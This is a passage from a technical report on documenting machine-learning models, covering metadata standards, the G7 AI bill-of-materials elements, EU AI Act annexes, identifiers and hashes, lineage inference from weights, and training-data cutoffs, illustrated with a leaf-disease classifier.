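A publisher who needs several formats should keep one detailed record and generate the others from it. Converting a record to DataCite and then to another format would lose information, because DataCite has no relation that specifically means "trained on".

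### How eleven standards scored

Gesese and colleagues compared eleven metadata standards on five criteria. They gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

| Standard | Relevant to machine learning | Used by research platforms | Formal meaning | Supports FAIR | Mature and stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema.org | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DataCite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
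| DCAT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Croissant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model cards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FAIR4ML | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ML Schema | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OntoDM-core | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exposé | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DMOP | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MEX | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

DCAT is a vocabulary for catalogues of data. The last five rows are vocabularies for experiments and data analysis.

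None of the eleven standards meets all five criteria. The general ones are mature and widely used but cover little about models, while research platforms have hardly adopted most of the specialised ones.

The total scores are a poor basis for choosing a format. Croissant and Schema.org would tie for first with 4.5 points each, but Croissant describes datasets, and Schema.org has no terms of its own for a model's architecture or training. DCAT would rank above FAIR4ML, by 4 points to 3, even though it scored zero for relevance to machine learning. The scores are also approximate. For instance, Croissant gets full marks for adoption, although the text describes it as "still emerging".

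The survey didn't score CycloneDX or SPDX, and covered the Hugging Face header only as part of model cards. Two of its authors, Castro and Solanki, also worked on FAIR4ML, but they don't seem to have favoured it, because it scored zero for both adoption and maturity.

Gesese and colleagues also found that most standards describe a fixed snapshot of a model and are poorly suited to one that keeps changing. Until the standards improve, a publisher should write a new record for each release and keep the old ones.

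### The G7 minimum elements

Official bodies have begun to list the fields they expect. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for AI bills of materials, after work led by the German and Italian agencies. The list is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a data format. The French agency's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (ANSSI, 2026), presents it as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a bill.

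The full list has 50 elements in seven groups, and 13 of them describe a model. The table applies these to the leaf classifier.

| Element | What it should contain | Leaf classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The producer's name for the model | Leaf disease classifier |
| Identifier | At least one unique identifier | Address of the exact revision in the repository |
| Version | The producer's version, or "unknown" | 1.0 |
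| Timestamp | Latest update, or the release date | March or April 2026 |
| Producer | Whoever created the model | The university laboratory |
| Description | Abilities, known limits and lineage | Recognises 12 diseases; made from the encoder |
| Hash value | A fingerprint calculated from the model file | A string of 64 characters |
| Hash algorithm | The method for calculating the fingerprint | SHA-256 |
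| Properties | Architecture, size and settings | A convolutional network |
| Input-output properties | Types of data and any preprocessing | A photograph in, one of 12 labels out |
| Training properties | Training techniques | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Licence | Type of licence and which parts are open | Research only, with public weights |
| External references | Papers, model cards and other documents | The laboratory's paper |

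The hash is probably the least familiar element. It changes if even a single weight in the file changes, so a user can check that a download is the same file the laboratory described.

Seven of the 13 elements have close counterparts in the general list for software that CISA and its partners published in July 2026. These are the name, identifier, version, producer, licence and two elements for the hash. The other six cover information that is needed for a model but not for ordinary software.

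Several elements are too vague to search by. The timestamp can be either the latest update or the release date, so a program can't safely use it to compare two models. The base model has no element of its own among the 13. The working group mentions lineage as part of the description, where it could end up in the middle of a paragraph. A better place is the "dependency relationship" element in another group, which can state that one component is largely derived from another. CycloneDX's `pedigree` field would also work.

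The guidance on producers also conflicts. The G7 list allows several producers, and its example includes every company involved in the original training or the fine-tuning. CISA asks for only one producer for each component. The laboratory can satisfy both by naming itself as the producer of the classifier and describing the encoder as a separate component with its own producer.

Ten more elements cover datasets, including their origin, licence and sensitivity. None of them is a date, a gap the G7 list shares with the ten recommended FAIR practices. The list doesn't include loss functions by name either, but they could be recorded under the training properties.

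Voluntary lists can still affect companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects customers to copy such lists into contracts and security questionnaires (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). This forecast is plausible because CISA already advises organisations to request bills of materials that meet its general list.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

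A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. The leaf classifier can't, so these duties don't apply to it.

The Act has two documentation lists for general-purpose models. Annex XI is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which can request the information. Annex XII is for companies that build the model into their own systems.

| Subject | G7 model elements | Annex XI | Annex XII |
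|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Release date | Optional use of the timestamp | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with maximum size |
| Base model | Part of the description | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training data | Separate dataset elements | Origin, selection, quantity and checks for bias | Type, origin and curation |
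| Training method | Techniques | Techniques, design choices and what the model optimises for | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Hash | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The differences arise because readers need different information. A security team uses the hash to check whether somebody has replaced a file. A regulator is more likely to ask how much computing power training used. The phrase in Annex XI about what a model optimises for is close to a requirement to state the loss function, although a provider could answer it in general terms.

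The Model Documentation Form combines the two annexes. It is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, and companies that sign the code can use it to meet their documentation duties. The form fills several gaps in the annexes with fields for the provider's legal name, any general-purpose models from which this one was made, and evidence of authenticity such as a hash. Each entry is marked to show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

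Providers don't have to publish most of this information, but they must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models must publish this summary too, but they don't have to prepare the documents in Annexes XI and XII if they publish the weights and details of the architecture and use. This exemption doesn't apply to models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

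Neither annex requires machine-readable documentation, so a provider can comply with a well-organised text document. The authorities can't search that document alongside other providers' documents unless somebody converts them all to the same schema.

Interoperable Europe's *MLDCAT-AP*, an EU profile of DCAT for describing models, datasets and papers, is a suitable existing schema. Version 2.1.0, released in February 2025, added elements to match the Act's annexes, and version 3.0.0, released in September 2025, added elements to match the code of practice. SEMIC, the team behind the schema, has since released version 3.1.0. The schema draws on the MLSea ontology, among other vocabularies.

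The AI4EOSC platform tested MLDCAT-AP in a pilot that ended in August 2025. The platform converts records to it automatically, so people who publish models there don't have to learn the format. The law doesn't require anyone to use MLDCAT-AP, but a provider that fills it in would have most of the material for the official documents.

Other EU rules may apply to products that contain a model. Morgan Lewis notes that the G7 list overlaps with the AI Act's documentation for high-risk systems, which include some uses in hiring and medicine. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a machine-readable software bill of materials for products with digital elements, and its main duties begin in December 2027. If the seed company sells a diagnostic app in the EU after that date, it will probably need a bill of materials for the app, even though the leaf classifier isn't a general-purpose model.

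### How many fields to require

Schema designers disagree about how many fields to require. Some favour a short list because publishers do the work of filling it in, while other people get most of the benefit. A student who has just finished a model can be expected to name the licence and the base model. If the form also requires energy use and the statistical variance of the dataset, the student may guess or give up. Publishers may skip even a single field if it is optional, as the missing licences in FAIRnets showed.

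Regulators and security teams are the main advocates of a long list. Suppose someone discovers that a public dataset contains images planted by an attacker. A company with 200 models can quickly find the affected ones if each record lists the model's training datasets. If the records contain only names and licences, staff have to search old code and ask whoever trained the models. Those people may have left by then, which is a good reason to collect the information at the start.

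CISA raised its general minimum for software from seven fields in 2021 to 17 in 2026, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. CISA says the tools for producing bills of materials have become much better, so customers can now ask for more.

This argument applies to some fields but not others. Software can usually take a model's name, identifier, version and time of last update from its repository, and it can calculate the hash. Together with the hash algorithm, these make up six of the 13 G7 elements, and they require almost no work from the publisher, although the time of last update still has to be labelled as the repository's date. Software can't determine what the laboratory intended the classifier to be used for, or which photographs the laboratory left out of the training. A schema can have many fields and still be easy to fill in if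 only a few of them need a person's input.

Confidentiality is another objection to long records. The US Commerce Department proposed that importers and makers of certain equipment for connected cars submit a bill of materials every year. According to Morgan Lewis, companies objected that the information was sensitive, and the department instead asked them to keep evidence of their checks and supply it on request. The EU's annexes contain a similar compromise. A company can therefore publish part of a long record and share the rest only with customers and regulators.

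For most public models, a sensible list of required fields would be:

- a unique identifier and version
- the creator
- the date of the weights and the date of the newest training data
- the base model, or "none" if there isn't one
- the training data
- the licence for the weights
- the intended use

These fields are enough for a first judgement of transparency, reuse and currency. The loss function and optimiser can be optional, since a user can run the model without them. Publishers should include hashes and other values that software can produce whenever their tools support them.

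A required field also needs a way to record why a value is missing. CISA asks authors to state whether they don't know the value or are withholding it. If the leaf classifier's training data were marked "withheld", the seed company would know that it could ask the laboratory for details, whereas "unknown" would suggest that asking is pointless. An empty field could mean either, or that someone forgot to fill it in. Some publishers will write "unknown" everywhere just to complete the form, but a catalogue can at least count those answers and list the fuller records first.

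### Which format to choose

A researcher who shares a model on the Hugging Face Hub should start with the model card's header, because people will use it to find the model. The creator, the dates and the intended use can go in the text below. If the model accompanies a paper, a copy on Zenodo gives the model a DOI and a DataCite record for citation. FAIR4ML is worth adding if the university's catalogue or another service reads it, but it has had little adoption so far and shouldn't be the only record.

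A company that sells or buys software should use CycloneDX or SPDX. Which one it picks matters less than whether its existing security tools can read the AI fields, which it can test with a single model. CycloneDX has the advantage of a detailed official guide to describing models. With either format, the company should agree with its suppliers on how to record values that have no fixed field, such as the optimiser and, in CycloneDX, the model's date. A provider of general-purpose models in the EU also needs the documents for Annexes XI and XII, which neither format provides by itself.

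A public repository depends on thousands of publishers whom it can't train, so it should ask them for the short list in a simple form and fill in the rest by software. It can then offer each record in both DataCite format, for citation, and FAIR4ML format, for the web. A repository that serves European public bodies should add MLDCAT-AP, using the kind of automatic conversion that AI4EOSC tested.

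## Identifying the model, its creator and its parent model

A user has to know exactly which model a record describes. The laboratory calls its model "Leaf disease classifier", but another laboratory may choose the same name, or the same laboratory may reuse it for next year's model. A record therefore also needs more precise identifiers.

### Names, versions, commits and hashes

A model's name is meant for people to read, and a version such as 1.0 is the producer's label for a release, so neither has to be unique. According to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), very few language models on the Hub have a version in their names, and publishers often put each version in a separate repository. A visitor to an old repository may never learn that a newer model exists unless the publisher puts the newer model's address in the header's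 `new_version` field. According to Hugging Face, if that model also has a successor, the Hub links directly to the latest one.

A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, is unique and should keep working when the files move. A repository address is also unique, but it stops working if the owner deletes the repository. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models it identified on the Hub, almost 5%, no longer existed. One deleted image generator, `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, left 3,038 broken references.

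Few models on the Hub have a DOI. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that models with a DOI are downloaded 29 times as often as models without one. Publishers may be more likely to request a DOI for a model that is already popular, so this difference doesn't show that a DOI attracts users.

A commit is a saved state of a repository. Its identifier depends on every file in the repository, so a link that includes it always leads to the same files, while an ordinary link leads to the current files. A cryptographic hash of the weights file depends only on that file.

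Suppose the laboratory corrects the README, then converts the weights to another file format without changing any of the numbers, and finally retrains the classifier. With invented and shortened values, the identifiers would change like this:

| Identifier | First release | README corrected | File format changed | Weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Leaf disease classifier | Same | Same | Same |
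| DOI of the release | leaf-v1 | Same | Same | leaf-v2 |
| Version | 1.0 | Same | Same | 2.0 |
| Commit | 7c1e | b04d | 19fa | e63b |
| Hash of the weights file | a85f | Same | 40c7 | d912 |

The name, DOI and version depend on the laboratory's decisions. For example, the laboratory could call the converted file version 1.1, and an archive might give that file a new DOI. The commit and the hash change automatically.

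The hash depends on every byte of the file and on the order of the numbers, so it changes with the file format. Two different hashes therefore don't prove that the weights differ. The laboratory could hash the numbers themselves, but other people could check the result only if they arranged and rounded the numbers in the same way. Listing every file with its own hash is simpler. Large models need such a list anyway, because their weights are often spread over several files.

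Identical hashes are much better evidence that two models are the same. Horwitz and colleagues point out that users often download a popular model and upload it again unchanged. The copies have different names and addresses but the same hash.

A commit can't replace the hash. If the laboratory keeps its phone classifier in the same repository, both models share every commit, and only a file name or a hash can distinguish them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises authors to include every software identifier they have. A paper can then cite the DOI, and a program can download the files at a fixed commit and check them against the hash.

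### The creator

The creator is the person or organisation that trained the model. The field should include the creator's name and an identifier, such as an ORCID for a researcher or a Research Organization Registry (ROR) ID for a university.

The creator can be confused with other people involved with the model, especially the uploader. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has separate entries for the model's developers, funders and uploaders, and for the card's writers. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) had to use a copy of the language model MPT-7B from somebody else's account after the model disappeared from the account of its developer, MosaicML. A program that took the creator from the name of the copy's account would credit the wrong person.

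The G7 list likewise separates the author of a bill of materials from the producer of the model. A customer may write a record for a supplier's model, and readers who find a mistake in the record need to know whom to contact. The makers of the base model belong in that model's own record, because otherwise users might blame them for a fault that the laboratory introduced.

A user who knows the creator's name knows whom to ask about a missing licence or a security problem, and has some idea of how the model behaves. Ritch compared language models by their weights and, with an existing method called PhyloLM, by their answers. Independent models from the same laboratory gave more similar answers (median distance 0.78) than models from different laboratories (1.16), probably because laboratories reuse their data and training methods. The weights were equally unrelated in both groups.

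A model's name doesn't show where its weights came from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) mention in *modelDNA* the Llama3-V project of 2024, which turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Anyone can also type a well-known name into a text field, so proof of authorship requires a signed record.

### The parent and how the model descends from it

The parent is the model from which the creator directly made this one. On the Hub, the `base_model` field holds its address, or a list of addresses if there are several parents. The Hub distinguishes four relations:

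| Relation | What the creator did | What a user should know |
|---|---|---|
| `finetune` | Trained the parent's weights further | The model may keep the parent's faults |
| `adapter` | Trained a small set of extra weights | The model won't run without the parent |
| `merge` | Combined the weights of several models | Every parent's origin and terms matter |
| `quantized` | Stored the weights with less precision | The training data are the same, but accuracy may be lower |

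The Hub infers the relation unless the publisher states it, which takes one more line:

```
base_model: encoder-lab/image-encoder
base_model_relation: finetune
```

This line is worth adding because the weights alone may not reveal how a model relates to its parent. Ritch measured how far different changes move a model's weights and found that quantising one model to four bits per weight moved them by 0.258, compared with a median of 0.141 for 59 fine-tuned models. Bin Adil and Aamir found that their software couldn't reliably tell a light fine-tune from a copy with four or fewer bits per weight.

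For quantised versions, Hugging Face suggests a separate repository that links back through `base_model`. This gives each version its own header.

The four relations don't cover distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs and needn't contain any of its weights. The G7 list counts this as lineage, but the Hub has no value for it, so the publisher has to explain it in the text. The `base_model` field also has no place for a commit. If the parent's repository later receives new weights, only a commit or hash elsewhere in the record can show which version the creator used.

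### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues used these declarations to draw family trees of the models on the Hub. They collected metadata for 1.86 million models through the Hub's API, then downloaded the model cards, which 67% of the models had. They represented each model as a point in a graph and drew an arrow to it from each of its declared parents.

Model family trees vary greatly in shape. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. It had 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had children of their own. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

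The researchers then asked how closely relatives resemble each other. They considered only fine-tuning, which accounted for 191,072 parent–child pairs, and compared the models' metadata, such as task, language, licence and software library. For each model they made a list of numbers that counts how often each term occurs and gives rare terms more weight. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is

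$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common.

Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, as expected, but two children of the same parent surprisingly resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If children changed at random, each would usually be closer to its parent than to its siblings, because the siblings would have changed in different ways. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes have a common direction.

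For example, suppose a parent has the terms "text generation", "English", "French" and "German". Two people fine-tune it with the same software, and both drop "French" and "German". One child has "text generation", "English", the software's name and "medicine", while the other has "law" instead of "medicine". If all terms count equally, each child has a similarity of 0.5 to the parent, but the children have a similarity of 0.75 to each other.

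Child models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to shift towards English, and they often have a different licence. Their model cards are about half as long as their parents', and around 30% contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some of the resemblance between sibling models may therefore come from the software that generated their model cards.

The comparison also gives large families more weight than small ones. A parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while a parent with two contributes one. The study sampled from all of the roughly 120 million sibling pairs, so popular base models dominate the result.

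None of this shows that siblings have more similar weights, although Horwitz and colleagues found that this can happen when somebody trains several models from one parent with slightly different settings. The main lesson for anyone filling in records is not to copy a parent's description to its child. Siblings are a better guide to a missing value. When Horwitz and colleagues guessed a model's task from the most common task among its siblings, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 60% when they guessed the most common task overall. A catalogue that fills gaps this way should label the values as guesses.

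### Missing parents

The family trees include only the relations that publishers declared. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found a base model in the metadata of 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on the Hub in August 2025, or 29.6%. Some of the other 70% have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but without an explicit "none", their records look the same as records that omit a parent.

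Sometimes the parent's name is in the text of the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 links between models and their known parents, mostly for fine-tuned models. A simple program searched the cards, excluding their YAML headers, for model names. It found the right parent for 54.3%, and that parent was nearly always the first model mentioned. The program would probably do worse on models whose parents nobody has recorded, because their cards may be poorer. Still, this is an easy way for a catalogue to suggest a parent to the publisher.

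### Checking a declared parent against the weights

The Hub doesn't verify the declarations. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that a declaration can be wrong without dishonesty, for instance because of a typo or because a third party re-uploaded the model.

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the weights themselves can serve as a check. For two models of the same shape, a simple measure is the relative distance

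$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{child}} - W_{\text{parent}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{parent}}\rVert}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If a parent has just two weights, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changes them to 3.03 and 4.04, the distance is 0.05 divided by 5, or 0.01.

Ritch developed another measure that works for language models of different sizes. It describes each layer by how that layer relates the word fragments both models use, then calculates an angle between the two sets of layers. The angle is 0 for identical weights and close to a right angle (1.571 radians) for unrelated ones.

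Ritch audited 101 declared parents on the Hub and found two models that appeared unrelated to the parents they listed. Both listings may still be correct. One of the models, Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, lists a parent with twice as many parameters, so somebody may have removed part of the parent's network and trained the rest heavily. Ritch's measure also misses the documented descent of Llama-3.2-1B from a larger model through pruning and distillation.

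The audit also found subtler mistakes. Eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights were about 100 times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base (a relative distance of 0.0009, compared with 0.095 for Qwen3-1.7B). The publisher had probably left out the word "Base". A user would identify the right model family but the wrong parent, since Qwen3-1.7B has had further training that the base version hasn't.

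These results suggest that most declared parents are at least related to the model. The audit covered selected families of mostly small language models, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole Hub, which had 3.27 million models in November 2026.

### Finding an unknown parent

When a record names no parent model, researchers can compare the model with many candidates. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) showed that models with similar weights tend to be close in the family tree, and proposed rebuilding whole trees from the distances between models' weights.

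Distance alone doesn't show which of two models is the parent. Horwitz and colleagues used upload times, because the parent was older in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented pairs. They also assumed that quantised models have no children, which is true of 99.41% of them. With these and a few other rules, they found the correct parents for 79% to 85% of the models in three families, compared with 19% to 51% for the earlier method. Without the rule about quantised models, accuracy in the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%, so a correct `quantized` label also helps to identify the parents of related models.

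*Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes using a third member of the family to tell which of two related models is the parent. If a parent sits at one corner of a square and its two children at the neighbouring corners, the children are 90 degrees apart as seen from the parent, but the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart as seen from either child. Real models have billions of weights instead of two coordinates, but separate fine-tunes still tend to move the weights in different directions.

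Ogawa and colleagues worked without the weights, so their method suits some models behind an API. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its children inherit most of this gain. If model B outperforms model A on the examples for just one task, A is probably B's parent. With the original training examples, the method identified 74% of parents in small trees built for the test, compared with about 17% by chance in the trees of seven models. With other examples of the same kind, it still did better on average than a method that compares the models' outputs. The researchers assumed that no model was missing from the tree, which is often false on the Hub because owners delete models.

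Merged models are harder because they have several parents. Bin Adil and Aamir take samples of the merged weights, $y$, and of each candidate's weights, $x_i$, and look for the proportions $\alpha_i$ that fit best:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The result depends on which candidates are listed. When they left out a model's true parent, the calculation gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44.

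Their software can also screen ordinary models quickly, reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. It picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 cases tested. That is a small test, and they describe a match as "statistically consistent" with descent rather than as proof. A dispute from July 2025 shows why this caution is needed. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Outsiders could hardly interpret the figure until they saw that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

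In tests reported in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), weights perfectly distinguished fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from independent models, but did not distinguish distilled models from independent ones. Someone trying to hide a model's origin may also be able to disguise its weights. Cataloguers should therefore record an inferred parent separately from the declared one, along with the method used to infer it, and ask the publisher when the two differ.

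### The entries for the leaf classifier

The laboratory's main record could begin as follows. The values are invented. The field names are in plain English, and software can convert them to whichever format the laboratory chooses.

```
name: Leaf disease classifier
version: "1.0"
doi: leaf-v1
repository: plant-lab/leaf-classifier
commit: b04d
weights_file: model.safetensors
hash_algorithm: sha-256
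hash_value: a85f
creator:
  name: Plant Laboratory, Example University
  identifier: ror:example-university
uploader: plant-lab
record_author: orcid:example-researcher
parents:
  - repository: encoder-lab/image-encoder
    commit: 52d8
    relation: finetune
```

The commit is from November and includes the corrected README. The hash is the same as in April, so a user can see that the correction didn't affect the weights. The encoder's commit should come from the training script or its log, since the laboratory may not remember which revision it downloaded.

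If a student at another university later quantises the classifier for phones, the new model needs its own record and hash. The student is the creator, the leaf classifier is the parent and the relation is `quantized`. The student doesn't need to list the encoder as a second parent, because software can find it through the leaf classifier's record. Listing both would make the model look like a merge.

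## Recording dates that show how old a model is

In a model record, "created" can refer to the day somebody finished training the model, published it or opened an empty repository for it. "Modified" can mean new weights or a corrected spelling mistake. A careful record keeps eight dates apart:

| Date | Question a user can answer with it | Leaf classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Which period do the training data cover? | May 2018 to September 2021 |
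| Data cutoff | How recent is the newest training material? | September 2021 |
| End of training | When did the developer finish computing the weights? | 16 March 2026 |
| Release | Since when have other people had this version? | 20 April 2026 |
| Repository creation | When did somebody open the project's page? | 14 April 2026 |
| Last change to the weights | Does an earlier test of the model still apply? | 16 March 2026 |
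| Last change to the description | When did somebody last edit the documentation? | 5 November 2026 |
| Withdrawal or end of support | How long will the model stay available and its developer fix faults? | None announced |

The last change to a model's weights usually happens on the date training ends, but quantising or merging a model changes its weights without any training. If somebody quantised a model last week, the copy's weights date from last week, but its knowledge is no more recent than the original's.

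### How old the leaf classifier is

As of 5 December 2026, the repository was last modified one month ago and was created almost eight months ago. The laboratory finished training between eight and nine months ago. The encoder came out three and a half years ago, and the newest photograph is more than five years old. A search for models modified in the past 90 days would still list the classifier.

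A seed company that wants to use a classifier to recognise diseases in this year's crops should check when the training photographs were taken. If it tested the classifier in May and wants to know whether the results still hold, it needs the date the weights last changed.

The encoder's training data could be as recent as June 2023. A program that took the newest date in the lineage might therefore give the classifier a 2023 cutoff, although everything the classifier has learned about leaf diseases comes from photographs taken by 2021. The record therefore needs a separate cutoff for each dataset in the lineage.

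Even a correct cutoff gives only the date of the newest item. Suppose the laboratory used 12,000 photographs with a cutoff of September 2021, but 9,300 of them date from 2018 and 2019 and only 400 from 2021. Stating the start of the period as well helps a little, and a count for each year helps much more.

### Date fields that mislead

FAIRnets copies its dates from GitHub, so the creation dates that Nguyen and colleagues report for its networks, from January 2015 to June 2019, are when the repositories were created.

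The Hugging Face Hub also records when a repository was created, and people can upload a model years after training it. These creation dates are accurate only for models uploaded since 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began storing them. Laufer and colleagues confirmed that every model uploaded earlier has that date. In a copy of the Hub's metadata from July 2026, which a user shared on Hugging Face, the earliest creation date is 2 March 2022 but the earliest modification date is 11 December 2020, so at least one creation date is more than a year too late. Software should read the timestamp `2022-03-02T23:29:04` as "on or before 2 March 2022".

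The Hub's `last_modified` field gives the date of the last commit of any kind, so a README edit, an automated commit or a file format conversion can update it without changing the weights. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, found that the README was the second most frequently edited file, after the weights file `pytorch_model.bin`. Automated accounts were among the most common contributors. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) also lists conversions between file formats among the changes people make on the Hub.

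Anyone with a copy of the repository can get a better date by asking Git for the last commit that touched the weights file:

```
git log -1 --format=%cI -- model.safetensors
```

Correcting the README does not affect this date. However, this is the date of the upload, so the laboratory still has to supply the date of training. A format conversion would also reset the upload date.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines separate timestamps for the model, the whole AI system and the bill of materials. The model's timestamp may hold either the date of its latest update or its release date. The system's timestamp changes when a supplier updates any component, such as a software library. If the supplier generates a new bill every night, the bill's timestamp will always be less than a day old, however old the model is.

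### When age matters

A model's age matters most when facts have changed since it was trained. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. The developer gives December 2023 as the model's cutoff, so a user who knew that date would have had a reason to check for newer rules.

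The data a model receives can change even if the facts don't. Castaño and colleagues call the resulting decline in accuracy concept drift. For example, after a leaf-disease classifier is trained, farmers may start using better cameras or growing varieties on which the same disease looks different. The classifier's weights stay the same, but its inputs look less and less like its training data.

Dates also help users find out whether a model has a known flaw. Suppose the encoder's developers replaced its weights in February 2024 because the first version handled dark photographs badly. The laboratory finished its classifier two years later, which suggests that the classifier uses the new weights, but the laboratory may have used a copy downloaded in 2023. Either the encoder's commit or the date of the weights used would show which version the classifier contains.

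If the developer has published a better version, most users should prefer it, but a researcher who wants to repeat an earlier experiment needs the old one.

A model's age matters little when the task is stable. A model that reads handwritten digits doesn't get worse with age unless people begin to write digits differently. Age also matters less when users supply the current facts themselves, as when they ask a language model to summarise a document.

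An older cutoff is an advantage for some purposes. Financial researchers test forecasting models on past events, and a language model that has already learned the outcomes will seem better at forecasting than it is. They need a model whose knowledge ends before the events begin, so a recorded cutoff that is wrong by a few months can invalidate the test. Much of the recent research on cutoffs comes from this field.

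### Two meanings of "cutoff"

A developer can state the date of the newest training data or the date up to which the model has learned a useful amount. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives both for each current Claude model. It defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date "through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff covers the broader range of data used.

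Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page, has only one date for each model and introduces it with the words "trained on data up until":

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Date on the help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |

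The help page uses the training data cutoff for the first two models and the reliable knowledge cutoff for the third. Anyone who relied on it would think Sonnet 4.6 was one month more recent than Haiku 4.5, but the difference is six months by either definition. A field called just `cutoff` can cause the same mistake, so a record should include the type of cutoff.

### How well stated cutoffs match what models have learned

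Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, looked for the version of a text that a language model had learned best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. For a text of $N$ word fragments, to which the model assigns the probabilities $p_i$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

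If every fragment has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. Cheng and colleagues removed the most extreme values, averaged the rest for each month, and called the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that training data came from before 2023.

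The old text came from general collections of web pages. A collection from 2023 may still contain 2016 versions of Wikipedia articles. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it often misses copies that differ by only a few characters. The Pile avoided the problem because its makers included their chosen Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained without these repetitions had an earlier and less distinct effective cutoff.

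Their method requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release, but Pęzik and colleagues needed only its answers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, then checked the questions by hand. They kept 1,713 on unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score suddenly fell.

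*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates and share prices. It measures knowledge on 1,340 of them, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US finance, 200 for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts high, slopes down and ends low.

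| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
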